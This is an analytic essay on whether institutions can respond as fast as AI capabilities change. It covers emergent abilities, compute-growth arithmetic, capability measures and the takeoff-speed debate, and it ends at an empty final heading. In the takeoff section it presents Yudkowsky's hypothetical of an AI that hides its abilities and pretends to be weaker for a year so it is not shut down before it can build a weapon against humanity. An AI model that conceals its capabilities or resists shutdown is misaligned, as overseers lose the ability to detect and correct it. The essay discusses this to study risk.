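# How fast AI capabilities change compared with how fast institutions can respond

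## What the debate over emergent abilities leaves out

AI governance is partly a problem of timing. When an AI model gains a potentially harmful ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, somebody has to notice it, judge how serious it is, choose a remedy and carry it out. Testers, companies, regulators and legislatures all need time to do this, and developers keep building stronger models in the meantime. Whether the response comes before the harm depends on how fast capabilities change and how fast institutions can act.

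Research on how AI abilities arrive has mostly not tracked them over time. Its best-known dispute is about emergent abilities, which look absent in smaller models and then appear over a narrow range of scale. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether this sharp jump in performance is real. People on both sides have drawn conclusions about how much warning society will get, but the graphs can't support those conclusions because they plot performance against scale rather than time.

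### Compute on a logarithmic axis

Developers train a language model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

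These numbers vary too widely to read easily on a linear axis. If the axis were a metre long, with Grok 4 at the far end, GPT-3 and every earlier model would lie within about half a millimetre of zero. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP is the same as the distance from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step adds ten times as much compute.

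Test scores plotted against the logarithm of compute, C, often trace an S shape, or sigmoid. Accuracy stays near zero, or near the level of guessing, through repeated tenfold increases in compute, then climbs steeply and levels off near a ceiling. Accuracy is roughly 1/(1 + e^−(a + bC)), where b sets how steep the climb is, and a and b together set where it occurs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves of this family to the top scores of several thousand models on six benchmarks (standard tests), and the fit was good.

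### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as compute grew by several factors of ten, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP.

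Another example shows experts failing to anticipate such a jump. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full-sized GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that redesign, using about eight times as much compute.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. Arithmetic is usually scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If errors on different digits are independent, which is close enough to true for this purpose, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. The average number of wrong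 digits is 5(1 − p).

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row brings the same improvement in wrong digits, but the exact-match score rises about 5 points between the top two rows and 26 between the bottom two. Small tests exaggerate the contrast, because a model with a 3% chance of getting each sum right is slightly more likely than not to score zero on twenty of them.

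Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the score by scoring the same GPT-3 family answers in different ways. Under exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, the same answers improved steadily with size. A jump that disappears under a finer score in this way is a metric artifact. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In a large public collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified.

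The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide small gains as they accumulate, though they thought this explanation was incomplete. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

Wei defended all-or-nothing scoring on practical grounds in a later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. That seems right for many tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) adds that long chains of reasoning are like long sums, since one wrong step can ruin the result. A sudden rise in scores can therefore reflect a real change in a model's usefulness, even when it results from the scoring method.

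### Smooth, predictable and slow

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article on the work for general readers, quoted Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Schaeffer drew a conclusion about prediction from evidence about smoothness. A reader could easily also take it as reassurance that there will be time to respond. But how smooth a curve is, how predictable it was and how long it takes are separate questions.

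Researchers have studied smoothness most. The scoring explanation is now standard, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists the choice of metric as the first thing to check in any claim of emergence. But scoring has not explained every result. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and it remained under continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into distinct clusters, again under a continuous score.

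The most detailed case comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined snapshots of small models throughout training. On a task of repeating a sequence, the probability a model gave to the correct next word stayed tiny, then leapt between one snapshot and the next. The leap coincided with a change in which earlier words the model drew on, and copying the new pattern into the earlier snapshot gave it most of the ability. These models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the leaps came within a single training run rather than between models of different sizes. Still, all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the leaps, because probability is a continuous measure. The US House Science Committee went further than the evidence when it described the 2022 paper as "debunked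 by rigorous statistical analysis", a description reported by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Predicting capabilities has proved harder than the 2023 paper implied. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, helps explain why. They followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, starting with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. On one science test, this was closely correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% after they rescaled the probability against the wrong answers on offer, as the scoring requires. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how much probability the model will put on a few particular wrong answers, and that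 fluctuates. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed away jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore predictability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that forecasts emergent abilities considerably better than the usual one. The researchers made test problems gradually easier by showing a model part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model steer its answers. Small models that score nothing on the original test can then solve some problems, which let the researchers fit a curve to compute and hints together and use it to predict accuracy without hints. In one family of models, accuracy on school mathematics problems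 stayed at the noise floor until 10²² FLOP and reached 25.9% at 10²³. Using only models with at most a thousandth of that compute, the method predicted the final figure to within 3 percentage points, while the usual forecast was 13 points too low.

So whether a curve bends sharply or rises smoothly doesn't settle whether it can be forecast. The hinted forecasts have limits. The researchers tested them on models that were already trained, and the method needs a benchmark with verified worked solutions, which few people will have for an ability that nobody has thought to test. The forecasts also give an amount of compute rather than a date.

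The graphs in this dispute don't show how quickly an ability emerges, because none of them plots success against time. Wei and colleagues plotted it against training FLOP, parameters and skill at predicting text, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo plotted it against parameters. If an ability goes from rare to reliable success over a tenfold increase in compute, the curve is the same however long that increase takes. With compute growing fivefold a year, the change would take about 17 months. If a shortage of chips or money held growth to 25% a year, it would take about ten years. A developer that already had the machines for a run ten times as large might make the whole change with its next model, and if that model came out ten weeks after the last one, outsiders would see the change within those ten weeks.

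Abilities can also improve without more compute. Wei and colleagues noted 14 tasks on which a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance where larger models trained on more compute had failed, possibly because of better data. When Zhang and colleagues compared successive generations of models built with the same amount of compute, the best attainable scores held fairly steady on four of the six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. An ability can therefore advance over several months while the compute used for initial training stays the same.

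### Transition time, warning time and response time

Three durations bring calendar time back into the debate. Transition time (T) is how long a capability takes to go from rare to reliable success, defined here as 10% and 90% of attempts. Warning time (W) is the time between the first reliable sign of a capability and the point at which it reaches a dangerous level. Response time (R) is how long an institution needs to detect a change, assess it, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

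T and W both depend on how steep the curve is and how fast developers move along it, but they can differ considerably. A hacking tool that works one time in ten may already be dangerous, because the attacker can try again. The danger then begins when the transition does, so W may be close to zero even if T is long. W can also be longer than T, because a model that answers 90% of chemistry questions may still be of little use in a laboratory.

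The choice of metric matters here because a partial-credit score or a hinted test can show progress while the exact-match graph is still flat. The first reliable sign then comes earlier, which lengthens W without changing T for the task itself. But someone must have the finer score ready beforehand. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps, and that doing so in advance for a capability like helping to plan a biological attack would not be straightforward.

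R varies with the institution. A company can withhold a model much faster than a parliament can pass a law, and detection and assessment alone can be slow. CSET notes that after OpenAI released GPT-4, almost a year passed before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. The trials suggested that it did not, but a worrying result would have taken just as long, and any decision would have come later still. Policymakers can save time by acting before such evidence is in, but early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

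The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how warning time (W) compares with response time (R). Much of the older dispute over "slow takeoff", the idea that AI will advance gradually enough for people to adjust, depends on the same comparison. An abrupt rise in capabilities is tolerable if the institutions concerned can act within the warning they get, and even smooth progress can be too fast for them. For the capabilities that could do serious harm, is warning time longer or shorter than response time?

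## The arithmetic of turning a compute curve into months

A scaling graph shows how much compute must grow, in powers of ten, for a capability to go from rare to reliable success. Dividing that by the yearly growth in developers' compute, also in powers of ten, gives the transition time (T). Both inputs are uncertain. Estimates of yearly growth differ by a factor of two or more, and nobody can measure the full width of the curve for a capability that has not arrived yet.

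### From the slope of a curve to a length of time

Models improve through better methods and data as well as more compute, so the calculation uses effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year of improvements has made each operation three times as useful. The model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

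With x as the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, the S-shaped curve described earlier gives the success rate p on a task as

p = 1/(1 + e^−k(x − m))

where m is the point at which a model succeeds half the time and k is the slope. One reason to expect this shape comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which found that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If success on a task is a logistic function of capability, it is then a logistic function of log compute too.

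Rewriting the equation in terms of odds makes it easy to solve. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is k(x − m). At 10% success the odds are 1 to 9, with a logarithm of −2.197. At 90% they are 9 to 1, with a logarithm of +2.197. The difference is 4.39, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k powers of ten of effective compute. If effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year, then

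T = 4.39/(k × g) years.

With a slope of 4.39, the climb requires a tenfold increase in compute. Halving the slope raises that to a hundredfold increase, which takes twice as long at the same rate of compute growth. Doubling the growth rate, g, halves the time the climb takes, T.

The slope of the compute curve differs from task to task, and researchers usually learn it only after models have improved at the task. They can sometimes estimate it earlier with the hinted tests of van Adrichem and colleagues.

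### How fast effective compute grows

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so g is the sum of a term for training compute and a term for efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 powers of ten. At that rate alone, crossing a curve one power of ten wide takes the 17 months worked out earlier. Efficiency gains shorten that time by an amount that is much harder to estimate.

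*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* illustrates one way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Among models built with the same recipe, a 2.7-fold increase in compute raised estimated capability by 0.168 units. Frontier models also gained 0.297 units a year that growth in compute did not explain. Matching that yearly gain with compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Across model families, the estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year.

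An Epoch AI post more directly compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. The post's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other estimates, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months.

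Experiments on small models give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also rests on small experiments, and Epoch AI converts its results to about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP.

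The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given capability level, and finds that this minimum falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | g, if training compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 1.0 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 1.0 |
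| Bengio and colleagues | 2–6× | 1.0–1.5 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2.8–4× | 1.2–1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50×) | 1.5 (0.7–2.4) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | 1.7 (1.0–2.4) |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 1.9–2.5 |

The estimates differ partly because these researchers measured different things. A developer reproducing an existing capability can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the first developer to reach it could not do. MIRI's figure is therefore suited to estimating how soon a capability spreads after it first appears, and probably overstates how fast the frontier moves. The small experiments leave out gains from later stages of training, so they probably understate that speed. Values of g between 1 and 2 seem reasonable for the frontier, though a higher value is possible.

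Adding the two terms also treats them as independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. Some of what statisticians count as better software may come from larger training runs, in which case a slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency gains.

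The compute term is also questionable. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The fivefold trend in large training runs may therefore be a poor guide to the most capable models, whose developers must have found more of their gains from sources other than compute.

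The value of g also changes from year to year. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text after their initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The faster rate will not last if this is right, but it could if AI models are speeding up AI research itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether this was happening at Anthropic in its heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

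A long-run average of g can be misleading under either explanation. If progress stalls for two years and then catches up in six months, a capability may move through its whole curve during those six months, even though at the average rate the change would have taken a year or more.

### A worked example

If a capability goes from 10% to 90% success over a tenfold increase in compute, the change takes 12 months at g = 1 and 6 months at g = 2. The curve is symmetrical, so if nobody notices until the success rate reaches 50%, half the time is left, which is 6 months at g = 1 and 3 months at g = 2.

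Suppose an institution needs 24 months to respond and the danger begins at 90%. If it notices at 50%, its response arrives 18 months late at g = 1 and 21 months late at g = 2. If it notices at 10%, the response is still 12 months late at g = 1 and 18 months late at g = 2. Half of T would last 24 months at g = 1 only if the curve were four powers of ten wide, which is more than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

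The alternative is to notice much earlier. On this curve, every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of success by 81. Two years before the success rate reaches 90%, it is about 1 in 730 at g = 1 and about 1 in 4.8 million at g = 2. A test with 300 attempts would probably record no successes even at g = 1. Real curves may not follow the logistic formula so far into the tail, but counting successes gives poor warning to an institution that needs two years to respond.

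Scoring each step of a job separately gives earlier warning than scoring only the whole job. Suppose a job has five steps that must all succeed, success on each step follows the curve above, and errors are independent. At g = 1, the success rate for a single step passes 10% about seven and a half months before the rate for the whole job does. The whole job then takes another nine months to reach 90%. A tester who scores the steps separately gets 16 or 17 months of warning instead of nine, which is ample for a company that can withhold a model within weeks but still too short for the 24-month response. At g = 2, the warning from scoring steps separately shrinks to about eight months.

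### How releases turn a smooth curve into steps

People outside an AI company mostly see the models it releases. The table shows the same curve at g = 1 for developers that release their best model every six months or once a year.

| Months since 10% success | Best model inside the company | Best public model, six-monthly releases | Best public model, yearly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
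| 3 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| 12 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Customers of the yearly developer see one jump from rare to reliable success, although progress inside the company was smooth. At g = 2, customers of the six-monthly developer see the same jump. Changing the scoring method would not remove these jumps, because outsiders could not test the intermediate models. Several developers releasing at different times would fill in some of the gaps if their models were about equally capable.

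The gap between internal and public models can be large. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' capabilities that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A regulator that relied on public releases had no way to measure the change that staff could track month by month, and the delay before release counts towards the regulator's response time.

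### Growth during a delay

The lateness of a response can also be measured without choosing a danger level, by how much a capability grows in the meantime. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a response time of R months. A common example is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* converts a doubling time of 7 months to growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.5 months to about 10 times a year. Measured doubling times vary with the period and the models, so the table uses two cases, 7 months and 3.6 months.

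| Response time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× |
| 24 months | 11× | 100× |

Suppose legislators start work on a rule when models can do one-hour tasks, and the rule takes effect two years later. By then, models can do 11-hour tasks in the slower case. In the faster case they can do 100-hour tasks, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work.

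Because compute grows exponentially, shortening an institution's response time reduces the growth during that time more than proportionally. If compute grows tenfold a year, cutting the response time from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth from a hundredfold to tenfold. Halving the doubling time squares the growth, so a response time that was tolerable at one pace can be far too slow at another.

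### What response time consists of

Response time (R) runs from the change itself, not from the first report of it. If its four parts (detection, assessment, decision and implementation) happen one after another, R is their sum.

In a hypothetical 24-month response, detection takes 3 months, assessment 6, the decision 9 and implementation 6. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples during the assessment alone. By the time the decision stage begins, the assessment results describe models with less than a third of the current horizon.

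Access to unreleased models shortens the detection stage of a response. Ready-made tests shorten assessment, which took most of a year in the GPT-4 case that CSET describes. A company or regulator that has agreed in advance what a given test result will trigger can cut much of the time spent deciding. In the example, removing all nine months of deciding would reduce growth over the whole response from about a hundredfold to eighteenfold. But the response can't be shorter than its slowest unavoidable step, so a company with excellent tests may still have to wait for a legislature.

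### The mismatch as an inequality

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, write the timing problem as

τ_capability < τ_response

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems, and τ_response is the time needed to assess those changes and implement an adequate response.

These quantities resemble warning time and response time but are not the same. The interval between changes depends on how often developers ship something important, not on how soon a capability becomes dangerous. If a developer makes a consequential update every month, the inequality will hold for almost any institution, even if each update leaves a wide margin of safety. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. They also measure response time from the start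 of assessment, so an institution that is slow to notice a change will look faster than it is.

They add a caveat that applies equally to the comparison of W with R. A mismatch in timing does not show that safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. One of their examples is read-only access to a database. An AI system with only this access cannot alter the records directly, however capable it becomes, so nobody needs to write a new rule each time the model improves.

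This partly addresses the problem the arithmetic raises. A restriction covers only the routes its designers thought of, and a more capable model may find others, such as persuading someone who has permission to edit the records. Postponing a release protects the public from the product, but staff may be using the model inside the company in the meantime. The developer also has to know there is a reason to wait, which requires detection and at least some assessment. The arithmetic is most worrying where no standing rule applies and the system is already in use.

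### Does "fast" mean anything without a proper scale?

Any claim that AI progress is fast or accelerating compares amounts of improvement, which requires a scale on which equal intervals stand for equal amounts. AI capability has no such scale, unlike length, where the step from 2 to 3 metres equals the step from 9 to 10. A model that moves from 20% to 30% on a test has improved, but nobody can show that it improved by as much as one that moved from 80% to 90%.

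The choice of scale can create or remove acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every seven months curves upwards on a linear axis in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. Capability indexes, which combine results from many benchmarks into one score, have the same problem. Their designers choose a mathematical curve to link capability to test scores, and that choice helps set the spacing between models. Benchmark writers also keep adding harder tests aimed at the latest models, which can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

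OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Yet two capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, showed no break in trend at that point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would affect the indexes but not the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is.

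Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem when they define a gap between AI capability and society's capacity to control it. Subtracting one from the other requires a common scale, which they do not claim to have. Rescaling two unrelated indexes to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of rescaling method would affect how quickly the gap seemed to widen.

The best reply is to use dates instead of amounts of capability. One can choose a threshold, such as a 50% success rate on a particular hacking test, and record when a model first reaches it. Replacing every score with its logarithm, its square or any other number that keeps the same order changes the threshold's value, but the same model still reaches it first, on the same day.

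On this reply, whether warning time W is shorter than response time R has a definite answer even if "twice as capable" means nothing. Warning time is the interval between two such dates, and an institution's response also has start and end dates. The transition time for a named test is also still well defined. Stretching the compute axis changes k and g, and may stop either from being constant, but it does not move the dates on which models reach 10% and 90%.

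Apparent acceleration can come entirely from the choice of thresholds. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, it passes one, two, four and eight hours at intervals of seven months, which looks steady. The same time horizon passes one, two, three and four hours at intervals of 7, 4.1 and 2.9 months, which looks like acceleration.

The reply also depends on models keeping the same order on a new scale, but rival measures of capability sometimes rank them differently. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 has a pretraining loss of about 0.876, better than o3's 0.902, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3. A rule for models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore cover only GPT-4.5, while a rule for models with an index score above 145 would cover only o3. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement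 learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o, which has nearly the same loss as o3 but scores only 127.

So dates depend on the measure, and somebody has to decide which measure and threshold matter. This is now a practical dispute between companies. Writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

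*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) supports the concern about missed gains. It estimates that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as scores at the frontier.

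Another weakness of a loss threshold is that the number has no obvious connection to harm. thezvi quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Thresholds on realistic tasks are easier to interpret, but someone has to build the tests in advance and decide what success rate counts as dangerous.

That last choice can matter as much as the speed of progress. If a hacking tool works one time in ten, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. In the worked example at g = 1, setting the threshold for that attacker rather than for one who gets a single attempt makes the danger date 12 months earlier.

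## Arguments over whether smooth progress gives time to react

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would transform the world. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the dispute. Yudkowsky thought AI would far surpass human intelligence within a few hours to a few years. People who study AI risk call this change "takeoff" and still disagree about how fast it will be. The speed matters to institutions because a gradual takeoff should produce weaker, less dangerous systems first, and people could learn from those before the dangerous ones arrived.

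### Weaker systems as a warning

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2018 that AI takeoff would be gradual. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be much faster than any past growth in the world economy.

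The forecast is based on the idea that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would still be very useful, so it would already be changing the world when the better one arrived. Similarly, if an AI project could earn its owners a fortune, a smaller project could probably have earned a smaller fortune six months earlier, and investors would not have passed it up. Christiano thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

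If takeoff is slow, as Christiano expected, people will see what is happening before it gets out of control. They can test systems slightly weaker than humans, learn how these fail and bring governments in, so they don't need to solve every technical problem in advance. But many companies and states would be building similar systems, with nobody in charge overall. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

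The definition allows less warning than it seems to. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows an example with human output fixed at 100.

| Time | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI matches human output | 1.2 | 101 |
| 3 years before | 3.7 | 104 |
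| 2 years before | 11 | 111 |
| 1 year before | 33 | 133 |
| AI matches human output | 100 | 200 |
| 1 year after | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling of total output comes at the end. Output almost doubles in the four years before that, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet two years before AI output equals human output, AI adds only 11% to the economy. An institution that waited for that sign and then took 24 months to respond would finish just as AI caught up with human output.

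Christiano also predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and this has happened. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress fits the intermediate stage Christiano expected.

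The economic part of the forecast is still unresolved, because world output is growing at ordinary rates and neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling has happened. But output has been a poor early sign of change, since it gave little indication that AI was taking over most of the programming at a leading AI company.

### Progress that looks gradual afterwards

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on some measure and still surprise people at the time, because they may learn which measure mattered only afterwards. The history of the dispute illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ, which researchers can measure only vaguely, triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark score in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.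 Someone who later found the right measure could plot all this progress as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but that would not have helped anyone at the time.

Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth changes in ability produce smooth changes in effect. One of his comparisons was with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average but keeps growing if each causes 1.001. Similarly, a small gain in AI's ability to do AI research might be enough to turn a series of improvements that dies out into one that keeps growing.

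The other comparison was with evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase changed little, while the second led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such improvements early.

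Christiano's answer is persuasive for abilities that companies are trying to sell. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities that appear as by-products, because he accepted that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly. A company training a model to write software may monitor the model's programming scores much more closely than its ability to break into other people's software.

Even when weaker systems exist, outsiders may not see them. Regulators can keep imperfect products off the market, so Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI could also hide its abilities. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. If it expects people to shut it down once they notice, it has reason to pretend to be weaker than it is for a year. Its capability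 would then grow smoothly, but the warning time (W) would be close to zero.

The two also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Christiano expected the world to be thoroughly alarmed by the time extremely powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky cited COVID-19, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators moved slowly and governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories. A list of claims from the 2021 discussions by MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, includes a prediction that governments would not prepare for AI's effects, coordinate over them or deal with them competently. If so, more warning would help less than Christiano hoped, because response time (R) would stay long.

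Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until AI caused a catastrophe. Growth has been ordinary so far, but this is weak evidence for his view because growth would also be ordinary if AI were nowhere near a catastrophe. He also expected one crucial discovery to matter more than steady improvement, and the evidence for this is mixed. Larger training runs, better data and many changes of method have all contributed to progress, as Christiano's view would suggest. The Transformer is the best candidate for a crucial discovery, since its advantage over the older design grew with scale.

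### Three years without a jump

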